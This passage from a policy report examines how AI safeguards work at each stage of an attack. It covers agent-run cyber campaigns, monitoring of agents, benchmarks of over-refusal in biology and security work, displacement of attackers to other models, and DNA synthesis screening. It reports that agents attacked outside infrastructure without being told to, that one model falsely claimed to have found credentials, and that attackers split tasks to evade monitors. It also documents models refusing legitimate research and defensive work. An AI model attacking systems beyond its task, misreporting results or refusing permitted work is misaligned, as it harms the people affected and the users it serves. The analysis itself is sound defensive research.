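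Barrett's results are also less clear-cut than the contrast suggests. In the detailed analysis, lateral movement and privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions) are also among the stages with the most influence, and there is no consistent pattern across the nine scenarios. For the best AI of late 2025, initial access was among the most important stages in many scenarios but had a negative effect in others.

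The range tests are better evidence than expert estimates of what an agent can do inside a network, because an agent actually attempts the attack. They don't measure how much AI helps attackers get in, so expert estimates are still useful there. Neither method can identify a permanent bottleneck. Folkerts and colleagues' results predate the models that now finish the range most of the time, and those models evidently get past lateral movement and exfiltration on this range.

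### What real attackers hand over to AI

Google's records show attackers using AI at every stage of the kill chain. Many of the examples are ordinary office or programming work, such as researching an organisation, fixing a script or making a message more convincing. The records show what attackers wanted help with, but not whether the help made an attack succeed. Even so, they suggest that a safeguard at any single stage would not cover most misuse.

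Some attackers have since handed AI much more of the work. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The agent helped with reconnaissance, breaking in, choosing what to steal and deciding how much to demand.

Three months later, the company described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as going from reconnaissance to a break-in. The group succeeded in only a few cases. Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that didn't work, so people still had to check its results.

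In this campaign, the operators chose the targets themselves and delegated most of the other work to the agent. That division of labour seems natural for a spy agency, which knows what it wants but has too few skilled staff to pursue every target at once. A safeguard that covered only target selection would have missed most of what the agent did.

An agent can also attack someone without being told to. In 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into an outside organisation's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later built a test to see whether its models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of completing a difficult task. With its usual safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Safeguards that judge only the user's request would not cover this kind of attack, because the request may be legitimate.

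These reports have the same gaps as Anthropic's biological cases, and a developer may also never learn what happened to the victims. The published campaigns therefore prove that attackers can delegate most of an attack chain to an agent, but they don't show how often they do.

### Why cyberattacks have fewer physical barriers

In a cyberattack, an AI agent can act by entering commands into a computer, whereas a person has to carry out any laboratory procedure that a language model describes. The attacker doesn't need manual skill or a supply of materials, and the model already has much of the skill that human experts took years to learn. This is why Anterola and colleagues treat physical barriers as a major difference between cyberattacks and attacks that require laboratory work.

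Feedback is also much faster than in a laboratory, since an agent usually sees an error message within seconds and can try something else. Easy retries make an unreliable agent much more dangerous. If an agent finishes an attack 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts give it a 94% chance of at least one success. Spending more on computing also helps within a single attempt. When Folkerts and colleagues raised a model's budget tenfold, Anterola and colleagues report, gains on the range reached up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

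These advantages are smaller on a well-defended network, where a failed attempt may alert someone. Human defenders and their software create some of the difficulty that physical obstacles create in biology. These barriers are weaker in that a more capable agent may learn to get past them, but defenders can also improve them. A software company can fix a flaw for all its customers once it knows about it, whereas nobody can send out an update that makes a virus harder to grow.

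Some non-technical limits also remain. The simulated experts in Barrett's study expected only modest growth in the number of attacks each criminal attempts, because more attacks require more infrastructure and increase the risk of arrest. Physical equipment may also limit attacks on industrial systems, but the evidence is thin. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial system. The early version of Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the machinery. The newer version finished the range in three of ten attempts.

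### What if one agent runs the whole attack?

Stage-by-stage blocking relies on attackers asking for help with each stage separately. An agent may instead receive one broad goal and choose the steps itself. It can repeat reconnaissance each time it reaches a new machine, and it may return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. This makes it hard for a classifier to label each message with the right stage.

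But delegation also gives the developer more to look at. If an agent running on the developer's servers carries out the attack, its commands and the responses from the victim's systems pass through those servers. The developer can watch the attack as it happens instead of inferring it from a few questions.

A long attack also gives a monitor many chances to detect it. If a monitor has a 5% chance of recognising and stopping the attack at each of 32 steps, and those chances are independent, it will stop 81% of attacks before they finish. In practice, a monitor that misses one step will often miss the next for the same reason, so the real figure would be lower. False alarms also add up over many steps. A monitor that wrongly stops one harmless step in a thousand would interrupt about 3% of legitimate users' 32-step tasks.

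Blocking a single stage can stop a novice who relies on the agent for everything. The group behind the spying campaign presumably could have done much of the work itself, so a refusal would have slowed the attack but not necessarily stopped it.

Attackers can also divide the work so that no single conversation reveals it. OpenAI warns that a user can take steps that are each permissible, spread them over several sessions, accounts, products and tools, and combine them to cause harm. The company therefore assesses cyber risk across a whole operation or campaign, and asks whether the model reduces the skill, time or money needed to carry it out. This makes sense, but it requires the developer to link activity that an attacker is trying to keep separate.

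Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not show whether it is doing harm. Companies pay security testers to break into their networks, and a tester's agent may enter the same commands as a criminal's. The tester has the network owner's permission, but a developer can't tell that from the commands. For the most capable agents, a developer may therefore need to know who the user is and what they have permission to attack, which trusted access schemes try to establish.

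When the developer stops an agent, it matters how far the attack has gone. RAND found that one AI model could build on a different model's progress against the same system, which saved time and money. An agent that refuses only when it is about to steal data may therefore leave behind a network that another agent or a person can finish attacking. Stopping the agent before it gains access avoids this problem, but at that point its work looks most like that of a defender searching for flaws to fix.

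## What does a safeguard cost legitimate users at each stage?

Many groups, including defenders looking for flaws to fix, ask questions that resemble an attacker's. How many of them a safeguard turns away depends less on the stage of the attack it targets than on how often people ask about the same thing for ordinary reasons.

### Who else asks these questions?

At the target selection stage, travellers ask when a station is busiest and which entrance to use, and journalists ask how a power plant works and who protects it. People who use wheelchairs want to know where a building's lifts are. A company's IT staff check which of its computers outsiders can see. Almost none of these people mean harm.

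Acquisition questions vary more. Anyone may ask where to buy a common household product, but questions about regulated biological material come mostly from laboratory staff. In cybersecurity, testers ask how to find a flaw and use it to get into a system.

At the logistics stage, event planners ask how to get people and equipment across a city on time, and engineers ask how to make a device work reliably outdoors. These questions give no sign of an attack. Even questions about formulation can come from legitimate users, because drug and vaccine developers do related work.

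Privacy advocates, reporters protecting a source and people hiding from a violent partner all ask questions about evasion. Security testers also need to know how intruders avoid alarms, because clients hire them to test the alarms. A question about getting a restricted order past a supplier's checks has far fewer innocent explanations, but the person asking may be testing those checks for the supplier.

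Every stage includes both common and rare requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compares two nearly identical requests that the kill chain and ATT&CK classify in the same way, so a rule for the whole stage would treat them alike. Cybersecurity experts judged the request about an ordinary office computer to be low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the one about a specialised network device to be riskier and quite uncommon.

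Linder and colleagues want developers to consider five things before refusing: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer requires, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The last is closest to a measure of how much a refusal burdens legitimate users. It is hard to estimate because experts' answers depended heavily on where they had worked, so Linder and colleagues recommend using data on real requests instead. They add that the ratio of harmful to legitimate requests may matter more than the number of legitimate ones.

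### Why a narrow topic is cheaper to guard

The base rate is the share of requests that come from people who intend harm. Suppose 10 million people ask about a broad topic, such as public buildings, and 10 of them are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones. The table compares this with a narrow topic that receives only 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. All the numbers are invented.

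| | Broad topic | Narrow topic |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful requests | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful requests caught | 9 | 9 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | About 50,000 | About 50 |
| Chance that a flagged request is harmful | About 1 in 5,600 | About 1 in 7 |

The classifier is equally accurate in both cases and catches the same nine people, but the broad topic produces a thousand times as many false alarms. When harmful requests are rare, a simple approximation gives the number of false alarms for each harmful request caught:

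false alarms per catch ≈ (false-alarm rate ÷ catch rate) ÷ base rate

A better classifier would help, but the developer would need to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 200,000 to reduce false alarms on the broad topic to 50.

If human reviewers checked flagged requests instead of the system refusing them, users would keep their answers, but reviewers would read 50,000 innocent conversations on the broad topic. At five minutes each, reviewing the broad topic's flags would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. The narrow topic's flags would take one person about five hours.

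Blocking a harmful request also reduces risk less where the model provides little uplift. Suppose AI doubles an attacker's chance of passing the stage that involves the narrow topic, but raises the chance of passing the stage that involves the broad topic by only 5%. Blocking 90% of the harmful requests would then cut the risk of a successful attack by 45% in the narrow case and about 4% in the broad one. For each percentage point of risk removed, a safeguard on the broad topic would cause roughly 10,000 times as many false alarms.

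The comparison understates false alarms in narrow topics because it assumes the same rate for both, and nearly every question in a narrow, dangerous field looks a little like an attacker's. If the classifier flagged 40% of legitimate requests there, it would produce about 4,000 false alarms instead of 50. That is still far fewer than 50,000, but the same small group of specialists would receive most of them. Even at a 0.5% rate, a researcher who made 200 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one refusal.

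Some refusals also harm legitimate users more than others. If an AI won't answer a traveller's question about a station, the traveller can look at the station's website. An attacker can do the same, so the refusal does little harm and little good. A specialist who is refused may have no comparable substitute. Counting false alarms therefore somewhat overstates the harm of guarding broad topics, though probably not by a factor of a thousand.

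Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common harmful intent is among users, and the companies can only estimate it, since users rarely reveal their intentions. Harmful intent may be rare even in a group that a developer has good reason to watch, such as the hostile states' institutions whose activity Anthropic reviewed.

### How often do models refuse ordinary biology?

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that false-alarm rates in biology are often far above 0.5%. The first, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), has two sets of tasks written by 14 experts. The 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain words that sound dangerous, such as "pathogen". The other 46 are fictional requests that look like normal research but conceal a hazard. A model usually has to analyse an attached file, such as a genetic sequence, to detect the hazard.

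Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 configurations, each combining one of ten models with software that let it work as an agent. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both sets.

Refusal rates for hazardous tasks and ordinary studies rose and fell together across the configurations, with a correlation of 0.91 (the maximum is 1). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the safeguards mostly react to wording. A safeguard that responded to the biology should refuse more of the hazardous tasks than of the ordinary studies. Reacting to alarming vocabulary makes a safeguard refuse a vaccine study that mentions a pathogen and miss a dangerous sequence in a file with a dull name.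 Making such a safeguard stricter increases both kinds of refusal, because the hazardous tasks also contain some technical language that can trigger it.

The correlation alone is fairly weak evidence for this. Some developers may be more cautious than others, which would produce a correlation even if every safeguard assessed the biology accurately. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is stronger evidence, because general caution wouldn't explain more refusals on the safer tasks.

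The source of the refusals also fits the explanation. In most configurations, the majority came from the provider's filter, which blocks a request before the model has reasoned about it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues then asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when simply given the task. But GPT-5.5 also rejected more legitimate work. In one configuration, it rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. More reasoning may help models find more hazards, but this test doesn't show that it makes their refusals more accurate overall.

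Wintermute and colleagues call the evidence that reasoning helps preliminary, because the filters blocked so many requests that few runs tested the models' own judgement. They also caution that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe. Much of the work is dual-use, and a developer might reasonably refuse some of it, although that would be a stricter standard than the one applied by the journals that published the research. They think an assistant open to everyone should have different limits from a service for verified scientists, so their benchmark doesn't set a correct refusal rate.

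### Why a high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe

The second benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), changes the danger of a request while keeping the task the same. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests, 141 in all. In each set, the first request concerns a harmless human protein ("benign"), the second a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen ("borderline"), and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen ("dual-use"). *RefusalBench* gave every request to 19 models five times.

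The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Weidener and colleagues compared the models using Youden's J, the share of dual-use requests a model refuses minus the share of benign requests it refuses. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

| Model | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | All requests refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
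| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but hardly distinguished harmless proteins from dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by Youden's J. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request on this test, so Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests without blocking any additional dual-use ones.

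Youden's J has a weakness here too, because the dual-use requests still describe legitimate research, and refusing them would hinder a scientist working on an antitoxin. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used 15 requests with an openly harmful aim. Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6 and all four Anthropic models refused these every time. If 10 requests this blatant arrived among 10,000 benign ones, Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.7 would both refuse all 10, but Grok would also refuse about 300 benign requests and Opus 4.7 about 7,660. A careful attacker would be less blatant, and Weidener and colleagues didn't test attempts to get around the safeguards.

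Refusal rates also don't capture partial help. Nine of the models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave incomplete or heavily qualified answers to at least 10% of them. Some of these answers may be harmless summaries, and others may be nearly complete instructions with a warning attached. Weidener and colleagues didn't assess how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

Weidener and colleagues compared different kinds of work, which is the closest either benchmark comes to comparing stages. The four Anthropic models refused 10% of benign requests about predicting a protein's structure, 25% of those about designing a protocol and 84% of those about designing an enzyme. The refusal rates broadly followed a ranking, fixed in advance, of how directly someone could use the output, although some tasks in the middle were out of order. This suggests that the safeguards respond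 to more than the name of an organism. Weidener and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, so they can't rule out that the models reacted to particular words in the enzyme requests.

For a scientist who uses an AI agent, one refusal can end a project, since each step needs the result of the previous one. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six models refused every task. They also note that their own results cover each provider's full service, including its filters, so a high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying model is overcautious. Several of these models have since been replaced, and the exact percentages will become outdated sooner than the argument for measuring both kinds of error.

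### When the defender needs the same help as the attacker

When an AI model refuses to look for software flaws, those flaws can stay open to attackers. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an outsider run code on almost any server running PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI.

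OpenAI, which had funded Calif's audit, presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif, which had used only generally available models, was more cautious and said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. A refusal might therefore have only delayed the discovery. But delay can be harmful. Two teams found the same flaws within weeks, which suggests that an attacker could have found them too.

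The same knowledge became dangerous before PHP released the fixes. Several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). A safeguard that blocks help with exploiting a known flaw could be valuable during that period, but one that had blocked the original audit might have left every site exposed for longer.

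Finding a flaw is hard to separate from exploiting it. OpenAI argues that reports of flaws protect nobody until someone confirms the problem, understands its impact and tests a fix. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group says that researchers can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An attacker may be unable to reach an apparent flaw in practice. Researchers also need a controlled attack to check that the fix works.

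A model that finds flaws but won't help confirm them could add to defenders' work. The OpenAI programme that funded the PHP audit looks for flaws in widely used open-source software, and the security company Trail of Bits has joined it. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects. The volunteers and small teams who maintain such software then have to separate real flaws from plausible mistakes.

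### How often do models refuse defenders?

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which American college students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, and none about analysing logs.

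Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of the rest. The requests with these words may also have been riskier, so the words don't necessarily explain the whole gap. Campbell and colleagues found that a list of attack words predicted refusals poorly, while a measure of each request's overall meaning predicted them well. The models seem to have refused requests that broadly resembled harmful ones, which is slightly more sophisticated than matching keywords but no better at telling defenders from attackers.

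Saying that the work was authorised made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, against 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim and asked again, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, so there is some reason to distrust the claim, but treating it as a warning sign also leads models to refuse honest users who explain that their work is authorised.

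The 12.2% includes vague answers as well as refusals, and the models are now old. A July 2026 test in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) shows a sharper divide. Models had to break into practice systems or solve similar puzzles in one kind of exercise, and investigate records of past attacks on a fictional company in the other.

| Model | Refusals on attack exercises (of 117 attempts) | Refusals on investigations (of 93 attempts) |
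|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 0 |

The strictest models rarely refused to investigate an attack, so their safeguards do little to hinder people who monitor a company's network. They mainly hinder people who practice attacks for defensive purposes, such as security testers and students. All the attack exercises were legitimate practice, although the same skills would help a criminal. DeepSeek's capable open-weight model refused none of them.

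After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the attack exercises rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Verifying users' identity may therefore get them help that a written claim of permission can't. But Kassianik and colleagues warn that verification may not explain the whole rise, because the date and possibly the provider's systems had changed too. Sol's score on the defensive investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8% at the same time, and it is hard to see why verification alone would cause that.

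InternetUA reports complaints that even verified specialists may get a full answer one day and a refusal to the same request the next. Some teams have moved to open models that they run on their own computers, partly to keep unpublished flaws secret. In *The safety penalty*, a blog post from the threat-research group at the networking company Cisco, Bianco (2026) complains that restrictions slow down security teams while they respond to live attacks. Cisco sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the issue, but a delay of minutes plainly does more harm during a break-in than during a routine audit.

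### What can be said about each stage?

Almost no published study measures over-refusal by attack stage. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests how well models carry out the stages of an authorised break-in, is an exception. It recorded six refusals in 648 attempts to write or revise working attack code, and none in the three earlier stages, in which the models gathered possible weaknesses, filtered them and chose how to attack. Six refusals are too few to compare models, and several of the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, the count fits the later finding that refusals concentrate on work that looks like carrying out an attack.

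For biology, the evidence mainly covers research and design, which fall under ideation and enhancement. Refusals in these stages are frequent enough to interfere with normal science, especially when the output is close to something a person could make. Neither benchmark reports separate results for acquisition, formulation or release. Requests about formulation or release may be harmful more often than general biology requests, in which case a block would stop fewer legitimate requests for each harmful one, but a developer would have to check this against its own traffic. Many of the requests blocked by mistake might come from specialists in inhaled medicines, for example.

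No comparable measurements exist for questions about buildings, timetables or ordinary purchases. Almost all of these questions come from legitimate users, so there is good reason to expect that a broad block would place a very large total burden on them, although each refusal would often do little harm. Safeguards probably need to divide questions about evasion more finely than those at any other stage, because millions of people have innocent reasons to ask how to keep their location private, but few have innocent reasons to ask how to defeat a particular safety check.

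Developers could fill much of this gap with data they already have. They could label a random sample of refused requests by stage, remove personal details, and ask people from the relevant profession which ones they would expect a colleague to make. Wintermute and colleagues already label their tasks by biosafety level, type of organism and kind of request, so a future version could add the attack stage with little extra work.

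## If one stage is guarded, can attackers go round it?

A refusal inconveniences legitimate users whether or not it stops an attacker. If the attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, or switch to another method or target, the refusal may prevent very little harm. Researchers call this shift displacement. Published evidence of displacement among people who misuse AI is mostly anecdotal, but economists and criminologists have studied it for decades among hijackers, burglars and thieves.

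### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in the early 1970s, after a series of hijackings. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that hijackings then fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages rose. Stronger embassy defences similarly led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run.

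Enders and Sandler estimated how the number of attacks of each type depended on recent numbers of every type, then tested whether those numbers shifted when a new policy began. This method can detect attackers replacing one kind of attack with another, which a study of hijackings alone would miss. It can't show that the same people who would have hijacked a plane carried out an assassination instead. Other events in the same years might explain part of the change, since there was no comparable group of terrorists whom the policy didn't affect.

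Lum, Kennedy and Sherley later combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of research on crime prevention, they found about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. Each change was statistically significant, but the combined effect was not. Metal detectors may still have had a modest overall benefit that the studies were too imprecise to detect. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so the five are far from independent.

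A count of attacks also doesn't measure how harmful each one is. Sandler concluded that when attackers targeted people instead of well-guarded facilities, the result may have been fewer incidents but more casualties, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Displacement can also reduce harm. Someone who gives up on a pathogen and uses a knife instead has gone round the safeguard, but will probably kill far fewer people.

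This evidence is old, and there is little else. Public Safety Canada, a government department, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism strategies. As recently as 2025, Marchment, Clemmow and Gill were still planning to map the evidence on protecting crowded places (*Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets*).

### How often does ordinary crime move?

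Studies of ordinary crime are more numerous and more encouraging. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or riskier to commit, which included more than 570 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and in 27% crime also fell where the measure didn't apply. In the 13 evaluations that allowed the sizes to be compared, when crime moved to another place, the increase there tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

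Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks these results down by what the offenders changed.

| What changed | Number of checks | Displacement found | Spread of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and spreading benefits were about equally common overall because of the checks on place. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 28% of the time and spreading benefits 17%. An attacker who tries another AI model is changing tools, which is most like a change of tactics, and only 49 checks covered changes of tactics.

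The percentages also don't measure how likely a particular offender is to move. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. Many of the underlying studies were too weakly designed to establish what caused the results. Some offenders may also have moved to places or crimes that nobody measured.

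A later review by CREST, a British centre for security research, seems to contradict these figures. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies and a spread of benefits in 30 of 33. The results probably differ partly because CREST counted a study if it found any displacement at all, while Guerette and Bowers counted every check separately. The 30 of 33 may be too optimistic, since researchers are probably more likely to look for a spread of benefits when they expect one. CREST found few studies of changes in target or tactics, and considers this an important gap for crimes such as terrorism, where both matter a great deal.

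The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing argues that offenders move only if the new crime is worth the risk and effort. Many also stick to the places and methods they know. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures, cheque fraud fell sharply, with no sign that offenders had switched to other crimes. That is mildly encouraging for trusted access, which also relies on checking identity. But career criminals are more likely to move than opportunists, and a determined terrorist is probably more like a career criminal.

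It also takes much less effort to open another chatbot than to learn another crime. The crime studies may therefore be a reasonable guide to how often attackers switch from one kind of attack to another, but they probably understate how often a refused user tries a different model. The known cases of AI misuse support this. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after a ban, and the reseller that Anthropic banned came back within days.

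### When another model gives the same help

When a model refuses, attackers lose only the advantage it has over the next-best help they would use. In the earlier example, AI doubled the chance of passing stage B from 0.2 to 0.4, so a perfect safeguard there halved the risk of a successful attack. Suppose a rival model without safeguards would give attackers a 0.35 chance of passing. If all refused attackers switch to the rival, the safeguard cuts the risk by only 12.5%. If half switch and the rest continue without AI, it cuts the risk by 31%.

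Attackers can find better substitutes for a guarded model at some stages than at others. For target selection, a web search or a walk past the building may be nearly as good as the best model. Many models score near the maximum on written tests of ideation in biology, so if one developer's model refuses to help at that stage, attackers can get most of the same help from another. Substitutes are hardest to find when only the best models can do the work, such as carrying out a long attack on a network without human help.

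Providers also differ widely in what they refuse. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found in December 2025 that protection varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse. In *RefusalBench*, some models refused nearly every protein-design request, while others refused almost none. A strict developer bears all the drawbacks of its own over-refusal, but the protection it gets depends partly on its most permissive competitor. Refusal rates alone exaggerate this problem, because a permissive model may be too weak to give much help.

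When the same help is easy to find elsewhere, a developer may do better to answer the request and monitor the account than to refuse. Once an attacker moves to another service, the developer loses evidence of what they do, and the new provider may not be monitoring them. Legitimate users leave too, as some security teams did when they moved to open models. This doesn't justify answering openly harmful requests, since refusing those barely affects legitimate users.

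### How long does a lead over open-weight models last?

Attackers blocked from using a closed model can switch to an open-weight one, which is especially hard to control. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't withdraw the model, monitor all its users or ban them. Safeguards on closed models are therefore most valuable while those models are well ahead of open-weight ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured closed models' lead by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding when a public closed model first reached that score. For cybersecurity, AISI compared models on its own tests, and the research organisation Epoch AI published a separate estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

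| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the leading American model | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed by its tests. Epoch AI's later estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests. Epoch AI also published its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public in November.

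A model that is only a few months behind the leaders can still be much worse at the hardest tasks. The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on AISI's simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, the leading models achieved the most serious kind of break-in 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. At that time, an attacker refused by a leading model would have found it difficult to get equivalent help elsewhere on such tasks.

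The difference may not last long. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, released K3.1 Pro three months later and reported far higher scores on its own hacking test. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. On this view, a safeguard on the best closed model delays attackers by some months, and its value depends on how much defenders do in those months.

### Can a developer remove the dangerous skill before release?

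Moonshot tried to limit how much its open-weight model could help anyone with hacking by removing cyber-related material from both the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises (training by trial and reward). It kept the model's general coding skills. The company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

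*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model still solved 81%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the new model's other improvements raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, while the cuts lowered it by 9.5.

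The cuts have even less effect on an attacker who can choose between models. A rival company's open-weight model scored 85.7% on the same test. Releasing the uncut Kimi would have raised the best score among these open models to 90.5%, so the cuts kept it 4.8 points lower, about half of the 9.5 points they took off Kimi's own score. The benefit would be greater if other developers made similar cuts.

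Legitimate programmers seem to have lost little. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A score for the uncut version would be better evidence, since the cuts might have lowered the score by a few points. The model's coding skill may also explain why it remained good at hacking. Much of the work of exploiting a flaw is ordinary programming, so a developer can't remove all of that skill without making the model worse at its main job.

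Removing material might work better for knowledge that few other tasks require. Some specialised biological knowledge may qualify, although vaccine researchers often need it too. Moonshot's result also comes from a single test of one stage, and a tenth fewer solved tasks needn't mean a tenth fewer successful attacks.

### Controls that apply whichever model the attacker uses

An attacker who switches to another chatbot must still obtain materials or find a computer with the right flaw. Controls at these points apply to everyone, including people who never used AI. Controls on materials are best developed at the acquisition stage, and the skill required for later stages of biological work is a further barrier.

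Companies that make synthetic DNA can check both the order and the customer. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the customer check into three questions: are customers who they say they are, do they have suitable credentials, and do they have a valid need? Answering each question can be slow and expensive, and can involve unfair judgements. A new company or a small foreign institute may be legitimate but unknown to the supplier.

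The legal basis for screening DNA synthesis orders in the United States has changed several times. Under a 2023 executive order, researchers with federal funding had to buy from suppliers that attested to following a government screening framework. Several suppliers also screened orders voluntarily, and export controls covered some sequences. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and in May he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for stricter screening requirements and a way for suppliers to share data, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS regards model safeguards and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points, and recommends a standard screening system that grades orders by risk, partly to reduce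 the burden on industry.

Rules on explosive precursors, the ingredients for homemade explosives, follow a similar logic. A 2019 European Union regulation restricts the general public's access to certain chemicals above set concentrations. Most people never need the restricted products, so the rules affect far fewer buyers than a broad limit on household chemicals would. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions, so an attempted purchase can alert police to a plot. An AI's refusal to say where to buy an ordinary product affects many more legitimate buyers and doesn't alert the police.

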